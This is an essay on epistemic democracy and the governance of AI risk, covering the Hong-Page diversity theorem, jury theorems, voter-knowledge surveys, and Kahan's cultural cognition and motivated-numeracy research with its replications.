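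People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about whether skill with today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. If it does, a safety body should consist mainly of people with good records. Otherwise, a good record may be luck, and different approaches are worth more. A mixed body is a sensible hedge, and it may sacrifice little performance if the simulation results apply here.

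Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, doubt that the original simulation tests diversity against ability. Only twelve jumps exist, and nearly half of random teams of ten have all twelve and win by trying every one. Reijula and Kuorikoski therefore added a "stairway" to the ring, a rising series of points that solvers can climb only with particular jumps. Teams of the best solvers won when the team was small and the stairway needed few different jumps, while random teams had a slight advantage when both numbers were large. Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older model of Hong and Page's, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no choices and each solver can reverse certain choices. They found no systematic difference between the two kinds of team in that model.

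The twelve-jump limit also weakens the inference that because diversity helps, larger groups do better. A random team of 30 has all twelve jumps more than 99 percent of the time, and once a team has all twelve, new members add nothing. If society resembles the simulation, a small assembly chosen by lot will do as well as an electorate of millions.

A larger assembly would help if some useful ideas were rare, but a lottery is a poor way to find rare ideas. An assembly of 500 people chosen by lot has only about a 1 in 200 chance of including someone with knowledge that one person in 100,000 has. A deliberate search for such people, or an open invitation to submit ideas, would be more likely to reach them.

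### What happens when people disagree

Romaniega lists eleven assumptions behind the theorem and objects that Landemore mentions only a few of them. Under these assumptions, a large enough random team always finds the best solution, and all its members agree that it is the best. This implication is a particular problem for Landemore because she says that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in real deliberation.

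Even if real assemblies approach the ideal that the theorem describes, as she could reply, a small departure from it can make a large difference. In the example with four solutions, suppose solver 2 wrongly believes that c is better than d, and so moves the team from d back to c. Solver 1 then returns it to d. The pair, which always found the best solution before, now alternates between c and d indefinitely, and if time runs out, the result depends on who moved last.

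Romaniega proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity, using assumptions that allow one member to undo another's work. This result depends on the choice of assumptions as much as Hong and Page's does, and Romaniega doesn't claim that it describes society. Together, the two theorems show that the relative value of diversity and ability depends on whether a group can tell good contributions from bad ones.

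Landemore's reply to epistocrats also depends on everyone being able to see when a proposal is worse than the current one. She says there is no reason to exclude uninformed people, because one more uninformed person won't spoil the outcome when deliberation filters out bad reasoning. That is true in the model, but whether it is true of a real decision depends on the subject.

### Finding failures and judging how likely they are

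Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, use the term "evaluative consensus" for the assumption that everyone agrees on how good a solution is once somebody has explored it. They consider it much more restrictive than the model's other basic features, though reasonable for many common problems.

Finding ways a system could fail is one of those problems. Suppose a company invites people to try to make its AI model explain how to make a nerve agent. A chemist, a novelist and a teenager who is good at breaking computer games will try different things. When one of them succeeds, the others can repeat the attempt and see that it works. A failed attempt does little harm, and everyone can try again. Finding loopholes in a draft law is similar. If a tax lawyer points out that a company could avoid needing a licence by splitting its training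 between two subsidiaries, the people drafting the law can see the problem at once, even if none of them had thought of it.

Failing to find a flaw through this kind of search doesn't prove that there is none. Hong and Page also acknowledged that people with very different backgrounds may misunderstand one another. When Hankins and colleagues added miscommunication to the simulation, diverse teams still tended to do better, but how much they gained depended on how they worked together.

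An epistocrat can accept all of this, because the model supports letting many people contribute ideas but doesn't show that they should have equal power over the decision. A council of experts could run a public competition to find flaws in AI models, for example, and then decide by itself what to do about the results.

Estimating how likely a catastrophe is doesn't fit the model. If one member of an assembly says 1 percent and another says 10 percent, nobody can recognise the right figure on seeing it. An assembly that moves from 1 to 10 may be moving away from the truth, which the model's solvers never do. Page, in *Making the Difference*, treats prediction as a separate task from problem solving, and the formula for it, which Landemore also uses, is different:

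(error of the average guess)² = average of (each person's error)² − variance of the guesses.

Landemore takes this to mean that a unit of extra diversity reduces the group's error as much as a unit of extra ability. Romaniega objects that changing one term may also change the others. Suppose a machine will fail 10 times next year, and two people guess 8 and 12, so their average is right. If the second person guesses 20 instead, the variance of the guesses rises from 4 to 36, but the average squared error rises from 4 to 52, and the group's guess rises to 14. Varied guesses help when they fall on both sides of the truth, but if everyone underestimates a danger, their average will be too low as well.

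*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when people estimated quantities, whereas ability tended to matter more for hard technical problems. This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from Hong and Page. But researchers could check those quantities, unlike the probability of an unprecedented danger. In *The more the merrier?* (2018), an experiment on groups whose members worked separately, larger groups were not necessarily better at complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate. Since the members didn't deliberate, this is evidence about pooling answers and doesn't directly test Landemore's proposal.

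The model fits decisions about acceptable risk even less well, because it assumes that everyone shares a single scale of value. When people weigh the same risks and benefits differently, there is no single best solution for them to find together.

A yes-or-no decision can't satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions. With two options, the theorem assumes that at least one solver can move from the worse option to the better one, and that no solver always finds the better one. But a solver who can make that move always ends up at the better option, so the two assumptions contradict each other. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a referendum on whether to ban the training of more capable AI models.

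With more options the assumptions can hold, but the solvers still learn how good each option is before they settle on it, and trying a bad one does them no harm. A government can come close to this by trying a licensing scheme for two years and then amending it. It can't do the same with the release of a technology that might kill most of humanity, because the only conclusive test would be the release itself.

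## Surveys of voter knowledge and whether errors cancel out

Jury theorems and models of diversity don't establish how much real voters know or which mistakes they make. Political scientists usually measure political knowledge with short quizzes in election surveys, which ask who holds a certain office, which party controls the House of Representatives, or which presidential candidate is more conservative. Many people do badly on these quizzes. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Straight Talk About Economic Literacy*, cites findings that roughly half of Americans don't know that each state has two senators and that only a quarter know how long a senator's term is. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who wrote the standard book on such surveys in 1996, argue that ignorance matters because people who know more understand their own interests better.

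The usual explanation for low voter knowledge is rational ignorance. One vote almost never changes the result of a large election, so a voter gains practically nothing by studying the issues. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million and the better policy is worth $10,000 to the voter, the expected gain from voting correctly is a tenth of a cent. Even if the right policy would lower the voter's own risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the voter would pay $100,000 for that reduction, the expected gain is only one cent.

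This arithmetic assumes that voters are selfish. A voter who cared as much about 300 million fellow citizens would value the same vote at $3 million and have a strong reason to study. Caplan thinks people vote for what they believe is best for society. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which opened an online debate on irrational voters in 2006, he argues that rational ignorance can't explain why people who know little about a subject are so confident, or why they drift towards false beliefs instead of having no opinion. He thinks that some false beliefs are comforting, and that in politics holding them does the believer no personal harm. Someone who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking may ruin their life, while someone who is wrong about immigration or AI risk will usually suffer no more than anyone else. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. Elster and Landemore (2008),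 in *Ideology and dystopia*, call the idea incoherent. One difficulty is that a belief probably stops being comforting once people notice that they chose it for comfort.

### The miracle of aggregation

According to an argument called the miracle of aggregation, a largely ignorant electorate can still make good decisions because uninformed voters' random errors cancel out, so informed voters decide the result. Suppose 10 percent of voters are informed and choose the better of two options 80 percent of the time, while everyone else splits evenly. The better option wins with 53 percent of the vote, 8 points from informed voters and 45 from the rest.

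If the uninformed lean only slightly the wrong way, 46 to 54, they contribute 41.4 percent instead of 45, and the better option loses with 49.4 percent. In a large electorate it wins if

s(a − ½) > (1 − s)(½ − u),

where s is the share of voters who are informed, a is the probability that an informed voter is right, and u is the same probability for an uninformed voter. In this example, the uninformed can lean the wrong way by at most 3.3 percentage points. They could lean by 7.5 points if 20 percent of voters were informed, but by only 1.6 points if 5 percent were. A critic of democracy therefore has to show more than that voters' errors are systematic. The errors also have to favour the worse option strongly enough to outweigh the informed votes.

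When uninformed voters' errors cancel out, a small informed minority decides the election, which should appeal more to epistocrats than to democrats. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* explains that small well-informed groups also have a large influence on opinion polls, because poorly informed people more often choose "no opinion" and answer more randomly. Since informed people also tend to be richer, polls can overstate support for economically conservative policies.

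### Economists and the public

Caplan thinks voters' errors on economic questions lean in one direction. His main evidence is a 1996 telephone survey in which interviewers asked 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates the same questions. The economists were a random sample of American Economic Association members who worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy. Respondents rated 18 possible problems as a major reason (2 points), a minor reason (1) or no reason at all (0) why the economy wasn't doing better. The table gives some of the average scores from Caplan (2001), *What Makes People Think like Economists*.

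| Possible problem | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| The government regulates business too much | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| People are not saving enough | 1.39 | 1.50 |
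| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.57 | 1.63 |

The public and economists almost agree on the last three problems. On Econlib, Caplan reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two groups' average scores on all 18 problems, so they agree slightly about which problems are worse than others. Economists Sapienza and Zingales later found another large gap. According to Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else*, the public's answers to 19 questions differed from those of a panel of 41 senior economists by an average of 35 percentage points. About three in four members of the public thought a "Buy American" policy is good for manufacturing jobs, but only 11 percent of the panel agreed.

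Caplan tested whether economists think differently from the public because they are rich or right-wing. Adjusting for income, income growth, job security, gender and race narrowed the gap only slightly, and adjusting for party and ideology widened it slightly, because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat. Education had a bigger effect. The gap between economists and the most educated members of the public was 77 percent of the average gap, compared with 133 percent for the least educated. This is a problem for plans to give graduates extra votes, because by Caplan's standard even graduates shared most of the public's errors.

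Disagreeing with economists doesn't prove that voters are wrong. Someone who says that top executives earn too much may be objecting to unfairness, whatever its effect on growth. In Cato Unbound's *How Bad Are Voters* (2006), Estlund points out that political decisions are usually also moral ones, so there are no generally accepted right answers against which to grade voters. Caplan's evidence is stronger on questions that do have such answers. In a survey he cites, 41 percent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and only 14 percent named Social Security. Foreign aid was about 1 percent of the budget, so these errors were too lopsided to cancel out.

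Experts can also make systematic errors. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman notes in Cato Unbound's *Truth Isn't Self-Evident; Mistake Isn't Deliberate* (2006) that from the 1930s to the 1970s most economists held views that a free-market economist like Caplan would consider disastrous. He asks why we should expect the profession to avoid such errors. Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg say in *No-Bullshit Democracy* that experts can be at least as eager as other people to seize on convenient facts. In reply, a writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points to the large gaps that remain after adjusting for ideology, income and other sources of bias. But such adjustments account only for factors that somebody has measured. If economists had all learned the same mistake in graduate school, adjusting for their incomes wouldn't reveal it.

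Caplan also limits his claim, saying in *Reply to My Critics* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that the miracle of aggregation probably works on plenty of subjects. His data can't show whether AI risk is one of them.

### Simulating a fully informed electorate

Political scientists have also compared voters with better-informed people who resemble them, which avoids treating one profession's opinions as the truth. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this for the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed votes* (1996). The method has four steps:

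1. Record each respondent's vote, income, race, sex, education and other characteristics, along with a measure of how well informed they are.
2. Estimate how the vote depends on these characteristics, letting the effect of each one vary with information.
3. Predict how each respondent would have voted with the highest level of information and the same characteristics.
4. Average the predictions and compare them with the actual result.

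In a simple version, the second step estimates the probability that someone votes for a given candidate as

F(a + b·x + k(c + d·x)),

where x stands for the person's characteristics, k is their level of information from 0 to 1, and F converts any number into a probability. The third step sets k to 1 for everyone.

In a hypothetical vote on licensing powerful AI models, the electorate is split equally between renters and homeowners. Thirty percent of renters are informed, and 60 percent of those support licensing, compared with 40 percent of other renters. Half of homeowners are informed, and 50 percent of those support it, compared with 45 percent of other homeowners. Licensing loses with about 47 percent of the vote. If each group voted as its informed members do, it would win with 55 percent.

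Bartels found that the average voter's probability of supporting a candidate was about ten percentage points away from what it would have been with full information. Election results were off by only about three points on average, so most but not all of these errors cancelled out. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. A three-point error can change the result of a close election, and in the earlier example it was nearly enough to defeat the better option.

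Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, also discusses a less demanding test by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, who found that about 70 percent of voters chose the candidate closest to their own preferences. Elections with that same average can have different winners, depending on how the errors are split between the candidates' supporters. Suppose 55 percent of voters would be better served by candidate A. If 30 percent of each candidate's natural supporters vote for the wrong one, A still wins with 52 percent. But if 40 percent of A's natural supporters and 18 percent of B's do so, A gets only 41 percent, even though about 70 percent of all voters still chose correctly.

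Scott Althaus applied the simulation to opinions about policy in surveys from 1988 and 1992. He found that the public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been well informed. Martin Gilens showed that knowledge of specific facts matters as well as general knowledge. When he gave people facts such as how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, their opinions about policy changed, especially if they already knew a lot about politics in general. Other researchers have given people facts and found that their opinions barely changed.

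The main weakness of the simulation is that informed people differ from others in ways nobody has measured. In the licensing example, some renters may have read about AI because they were already worried about it. The simulation would then attribute their worry to their reading and wrongly predict that other renters would worry if they read the same things. Informed people may also differ in values or personality. The statistical test for whether information matters may be too easy to pass. In surveys from five elections between 1992 and 2008, replacing knowledge with the number of adults in the household, which has no obvious connection with voting, improved the model's fit in all five, and significantly in three.

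The method has some independent support, because its estimates are broadly similar to the opinions that the same respondents expressed after a deliberative poll, in which people receive information and discuss it before answering again. With both methods, most effects of knowledge cancel out across the population, but substantial shifts remain on a significant minority of issues. Someone who wanted to know what an informed public would think about AI could therefore inform a random sample of people and ask them, without relying on a regression.

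### Brennan's critique and Landemore's reply

Brennan used evidence of systematic error against Landemore in a 2014 critique. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes on his blog, Brennan argues that such errors defeat all three mathematical defences of democracy. The miracle of aggregation fails because the errors aren't random. If citizens' average competence is below one half, the jury theorem implies that a large electorate will probably choose wrongly. And the Hong-Page theorem doesn't apply because citizens share the same wrong model of the world and so lack the diversity it requires.

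The critique is a strong reply to the claim that the theorems alone show real democracies are wise, but the evidence doesn't support all of the critique. An average error of three points in an election's result doesn't mean that average competence is below one half, and people who share a mistaken view of foreign trade may still think very differently about AI.

Landemore replied that her argument is a model in which only the number of decision-makers changes. She uses it to isolate what numbers and diversity contribute, much as economists use simplified models of markets. She also argued for looking at what democracies do as well as what voters know. Competition between parties, for instance, might eliminate incompetent candidates before an ignorant public chooses. On AI risk, that would help only if party leaders could recognise a competent candidate.

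This reply defends the model but leaves open whether it applies to any actual country. In *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (Knight, Landemore and colleagues, 2016), Landemore says that democratic methods do better "under the right conditions" and that a more autocratic approach might do better under others. Fellow panellist Jack Knight, who also defends democracy for its results, calls the lack of attention to these conditions a weak link in the literature. A later critic, writing in Public Seminar (*Let's Keep Democracy*), notes that Landemore's recent work seems to rely more on evidence and less on theorems.

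Brennan has another objection that doesn't depend on how ignorant voters are. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion*, he argues that even if the many are wiser than the few, the whole electorate may not be wiser than the electorate without its most ignorant 5 percent. That is correct, but such a mild epistocracy might make little difference. In the example where the uninformed lean 46 to 54, excluding 5 percent of the electorate, all of them uninformed, would raise the better option's share from 49.4 to 49.6 percent. To change the result, an exam would have to exclude more than 15 percent of the electorate without excluding any informed voters.

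### How likely is a competent majority?

*On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) tries to estimate how likely a large electorate is to get a new question right when there is no evidence about voters' competence on it. The paper assumes that voters are independent, as in Condorcet's theorem, and that each voter's competence is drawn at random from a distribution with an average of one half, so that voters are no more likely to be competent than incompetent. Under these assumptions, the probability that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows is zero.

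Voters who are usually right nearly balance those who are usually wrong. Adding voters reduces the effect of chance on the result but also brings the electorate's average competence closer to one half, and the two effects offset each other. If every level of competence from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the majority's probability of being right will be between 24 and 76 percent in about two-thirds of electorates, however many people vote. The miracle of aggregation fails for the same reason. If a tenth of voters are always right but the overall average is one half, the rest must be right only 44 percent of the time on average.

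The probability of zero depends heavily on the assumption that voters' average competence is exactly one half. As in the jury theorem for voters of unequal ability, a very large majority vote is almost always right if the average is above one half and almost always wrong if it is below. At an average of 50.1 percent, the majority of a hundred million independent voters would practically always be right. Somebody who knows nothing about the voters might reasonably think their average equally likely to be above or below one half. The chance of a nearly perfect majority is then about one half, and so is the chance of a nearly always mistaken one. Romaniega also gets a probability of one half for a nearly perfect majority in a version where all voters have the same unknown competence. For an unfamiliar danger, this version seems more realistic than the one that gives zero, because anything that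 makes the question hard for one voter probably makes it hard for the others.

Romaniega's remedy is to give everyone at least one vote and more competent people extra votes, up to some limit. A large electorate is then again almost certain to be right, even if most voters are incompetent, provided that some voters do better than a coin toss, the limit is high enough, and the weights follow competence closely enough. When the uninformed lean 46 to 54 against the right answer, giving each informed voter slightly more than 1.2 votes is enough. But, as with Mulligan's weights, officials would have to know who is competent on the question at hand.

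### What quizzes leave out

Scholars disagree about whether a civics quiz measures anything relevant to good judgment. Even Bartels, who is not optimistic about voters, asks whether it matters if they can name the secretary of defense. People who know few facts can follow the advice of someone they trust, or use other shortcuts. But a shortcut is only useful if it is reliable. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought that Mexican-American voters had good reason to distrust President Ford in 1976 after he tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk. Bartels replies that neither he nor Popkin knows whether Ford cared less about Mexican-Americans than his rival did. A voter who judges the danger of AI by how sensible a scientist sounds on television is using a similar shortcut.

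Voters can also simply reward governments when things go well and punish them when things go badly. Bartels and Christopher Achen found that they often do this for events no government controls. In 1916, after sharks killed four people off New Jersey, President Wilson lost as much as 10 percent of his expected vote in the towns where the attacks happened. This kind of voting works especially badly for rare catastrophes, because when a government prevents one, voters see only the cost of the precautions.

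People who do well on political knowledge quizzes can still be wrong. Bartels notes that misperceptions favouring one's own party are often most common among the well informed.

The question in Caplan's survey closest to current arguments about AI is whether technology was displacing workers. The public worried about this far more than economists did. Caplan calls it silly to blame technology for unemployment in the long run, since machines replaced most farm workers, who then found other jobs. The farm example is good evidence about machines like tractors, but weaker evidence about machines that might eventually do most kinds of work better and more cheaply than people.

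Neither Caplan's survey nor the election surveys can show whether people who understand today's AI systems are more worried about catastrophe than people who don't. A new survey could combine an AI quiz with a question about the probability of catastrophe, but a correlation between the answers would be hard to interpret, since worry leads some people to learn about AI and others learn about it because they work for the companies that build it. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they give a random half of the respondents accurate information, such as the results of recent safety tests, and then compare the two halves' estimates. This would show whether the information raises or lowers people's estimates, though nobody could yet say whether it makes them more accurate.

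## Experiments on group identity and the perception of technical risk

Caplan thinks voters keep some false beliefs because they find them comforting. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposes a different motive, which is that the wrong opinion can cost people their friends. His theory of cultural cognition holds that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they identify with. It builds on work from 1982 by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, and it describes a person's worldview on two scales:

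- **hierarchy to egalitarianism:** whether authority should follow social rank, including rank based on class, race and sex;
- **individualism to communitarianism:** whether people should look after themselves without interference, or society should secure everyone's welfare even if that limits individual choices.

Researchers place people on the scales by asking how far they agree with statements on topics such as reducing inequality or letting government restrict choices for the common good. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, so they tend to doubt environmental dangers that would justify restricting these activities. Egalitarian communitarians blame commerce and industry for inequality and more readily believe that these activities are dangerous.

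Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, explain why going along with one's group can be rational. Coworkers may shun an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither can change the climate by voting or driving less. Each therefore does best, as an individual, by believing what their coworkers believe, although everyone suffers if the whole country forms its beliefs this way.

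Kahan calls the resulting habit identity-protective cognition, meaning that people unconsciously judge evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. The theory predicts bias only where a belief has become a sign of group membership, and such beliefs are rare. Americans don't divide along group lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

### Science literacy and climate change

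The 2012 study tested this theory against the simpler idea that people underestimate the risk of climate change because they don't understand the science. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk from 0 to 10, answered basic questions about physics and biology, and worked on 14 mathematical word problems. If the simpler idea were right, people with better scores should have worried more, but they worried slightly less. The correlation with perceived risk was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

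Worldview made a much larger difference. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. Concern rose with science literacy and numeracy among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the best scorers. The best scorers were also the most divided over nuclear power.

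These correlations are very weak. A correlation of −0.12 means that scores account for about 1.4 percent of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists. The study is good evidence that scientific knowledge didn't bring the groups' views closer together, but much weaker evidence that it pushed them further apart. It also can't show why the best scorers disagreed most. They may have been defending their groups, or they may have read more by writers their groups trust. Kahan and colleagues said that their explanation needed experimental testing.

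### The same numbers as skin cream and gun control

In the experiment they had in mind, which Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) describe in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, 1,111 American adults read a small table of invented results. One version looked like this:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the new skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

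The rash improved in 75 percent of the people who used the cream and 84 percent of those who didn't, so the cream seems to do harm. It can look effective because 223, the number of users who improved, stands out. Other participants saw the column headings swapped, which made the cream look helpful. The rest saw the same numbers as counts of cities where crime fell or rose, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

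Of all participants, 59 percent got the problem wrong. In the top tenth for numeracy, 75 percent got the skin cream version right, but only 57 percent got the gun version right. In the study's statistical model, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. For people with high numeracy the gap was 45 points, which is 20 points larger, plus or minus 16.

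Kahan and his co-authors call this motivated numeracy. On their account, numerate people stop at their first impression of the data if they like it, and work out the percentages if they don't. Less numerate people may dislike the first impression just as much but can't find the mistake.

Later researchers have often found the political bias but seldom found that numeracy makes it worse. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numerate people to be more biased. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 western Europeans on the subject of immigration, using Kahan's worldview scales, and found that the bias was present but no stronger among the numerate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association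 between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures, and three mixed results, including that of Persson and colleagues.

Kahan's side objected to some of the failed replications. A 2017 guest post on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, complained that one team had changed the design by showing the same people more than one version of the problem. The original researchers also argued that small convenience samples don't represent ordinary Americans.

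To address the objection about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers agreed was representative enough, and tested them on five divisive topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, and this gap was the same at every level of numeracy. On gun control alone, the gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original pattern, but the difference may be due to chance.

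The bias is probably real, but skill with numbers probably doesn't generally make it worse. The bias may be smaller than the original experiment suggested, although that experiment's figures of 25 and 45 points are for people with fairly strong political views and aren't directly comparable with 9.3.

### Group loyalty or prior belief?

People who start from different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, even if they have no loyalty to a group. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a new AI model is safe and Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Both read a test report that finds the model safe, and both think that such reports are right 70 percent of the time. Ann should now be about 95 percent confident that the model is safe, and Bob about 21 percent. They still disagree, but both are more confident than before and the gap between them has narrowed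 slightly.

Suppose Bob thinks this company's reports are wrong 60 percent of the time, because it has misled people before. The same report should then lower his confidence in the model's safety to 7 percent. The two now disagree more than before, though neither has made an error in reasoning. This doesn't show whether Bob's distrust is justified.

This explanation seems not to apply to the table of numbers, since participants were asked what the data showed, not whether they believed it. But it is sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Numerate people with strong prior beliefs might do this, which would produce the pattern Kahan found even if they didn't care what their friends think.

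Researchers can separate the explanations by measuring people's prior beliefs as well as their politics. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and a match with prior belief separately added 6.1 points. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), however, Yu and Opfer found the numeracy effect among 1,000 online volunteers when they sorted them by prior attitude to gun control, but not when they sorted them by politics. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues found no real difference between Democrats and Republicans on tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Participants' answers followed their prior beliefs instead.

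Statistical controls can't fully separate the effect of group identity from that of prior beliefs. If a questionnaire measures those beliefs crudely, the estimated effect of party will include the influence of whatever the questionnaire misses. People may also have gotten their prior beliefs from the group.

An experiment can better isolate the effect of group identity if it changes how much people think about their group without giving them new evidence. Adding a party label to a claim is less informative, because the label also tells people whether a source they trust agrees with the claim. A registered experiment called *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, scheduled to run from August to November 2026, comes close to the better design. Its participants state what they expect from AI, then reflect on a randomly chosen part of their identity, such as their economic position,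 before dividing $100 between organisations. How they divide the money reflects their priorities more than their beliefs about danger, but researchers could use the same method with estimates of risk.

If the disagreement comes from different beliefs and sources, a safety test by inspectors whom both sides trust should reduce it. But people who are protecting their standing may find reasons to distrust those inspectors too.

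### Dread, unfamiliarity and the experts

The psychologist Paul Slovic, a co-author of both of Kahan's studies, had earlier explained fear of technology by features of the hazards. People see a hazard as riskier if they dread it, which usually means that it could kill many people at once and that they can't control it. New and poorly understood hazards also seem riskier. *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors ranked it 20th.

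The experts' rankings followed expected yearly deaths more closely, but that doesn't make the public's mistaken. Someone who cares more about one accident that kills 100,000 people than about 100,000 accidents that kill one person each has a different view of acceptable risk. Dread becomes an error only when it changes a person's estimate of how likely the accident is.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose between hypothetical regulations, and those who saw AI as unpredictable prioritized safety over innovation more strongly. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a German survey in which the perceived likelihood of an AI scenario had little or no correlation with its perceived risk. Ratings of "risk" may therefore measure how bad something would be, and a poll that asks only about risk can't be read as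 a forecast.

Dread and unfamiliarity also shift people's judgments of risk in the same direction, whatever their worldview. If they make people overestimate a danger, the errors won't cancel out, even in a country without political camps.

Experts have biases too, and these seem to depend on the subject. Kahan and other co-authors tested 253 American judges in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016). Both the judges and the public divided along cultural lines over climate change, but only the public did so when interpreting statutes. Professional training apparently protected the judges from this bias only within their own field. Even within an expert's field, training doesn't always prevent bias. Slovic and two co-authors reported in *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992) that toxicologists who worked for industry thought chemicals less dangerous than toxicologists at universities did.

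An AI engineer reading test results is in a position like the judge's. When deciding whether an employer's product could cause a catastrophe, the engineer is in a position like the toxicologist's. Findings about educated people in general can't replace evidence about engineers, but most voter exams would select for education. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents with more education, higher incomes and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others. This may be because they know more about AI or because they expect to gain more from it.

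### Does AI risk follow worldview or party?

There is some evidence that views of AI fit Kahan's scales. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in which individualists viewed AI more positively than communitarians did.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine survey questions about AI. The two largest groups were "Concerned Pragmatists" (43 percent) and "Extreme Alarm" (29 percent). People more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious, which Rafe and colleagues interpret as evidence that worldviews shape both judgments. But cultural theory predicts that people will fear some dangers and dismiss others according to their values. People who rate every danger highly may just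 be anxious, or may tend to give high ratings whatever the question.

Party divisions over AI regulation seem to be forming, though unevenly. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and conducted case studies of how several AI laws passed. Both parties supported regulation at first, partly because neither had an established position. Agreement became harder as AI got tied to subjects the parties already fought over, as lobbying became better organised, and as bills moved from general principles to stricter rules. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part in the survey, so the case studies are stronger evidence.

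Voters split most clearly over AI's economic effects and AI companies. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whose beliefs about AI's effects on jobs and prices matched their existing politics. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Republicans liked them more and Democrats had almost nothing good to say about them. The change coincided with a new administration that promotes AI. However, in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

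An experiment in late 2024 suggests that political argument about AI need not divide people. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy a statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician. A pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The statements had more effect on people who began with the opposite view, so opinions converged. People had little prior knowledge to set against the statements, since only 24 percent knew that chatbots work by prediction.

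However, the invented politicians had no party, and on Kahan's theory people would resist because of the party. None of these studies randomly varied which party's leaders took which side, so they can't show that leaders' signals caused the recent divisions. They also deal mostly with jobs, companies and everyday uses, and views of catastrophic risk could divide along different lines. For example, an individualist might welcome AI as a product but still fear a machine that nobody controls.

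### Choosing voters when groups err together

If the original motivated numeracy result were right, an epistocratic exam that selected numerate voters would produce a more divided electorate. In the replications, however, numerate people read the data more accurately even when they disliked the answer, which suggests that selecting them would improve the average voter. But it would leave political bias about as large as before, and it could change the balance between political groups.

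Suppose a country has two groups of equal size. On some question about AI, 75 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second are right, so the right answer wins a vote with 52.5 percent. Now suppose only people who pass an exam can vote. In each group, the share who are right is five percentage points higher among those who pass than in the group as a whole, but 70 percent of those who pass belong to the second group. The right answer now gets only 48.5 percent, even though the exam picked better voters from both groups. This example illustrates Estlund's demographic objection with a bias that researchers can partly measure.

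The example gives epistemic democrats little support. Without an exam, the right answer would also lose if the second group made up 60 percent of the population. Errors that follow group lines cancel only when the groups happen to be the right size, and adding more voters of the same kinds doesn't help.

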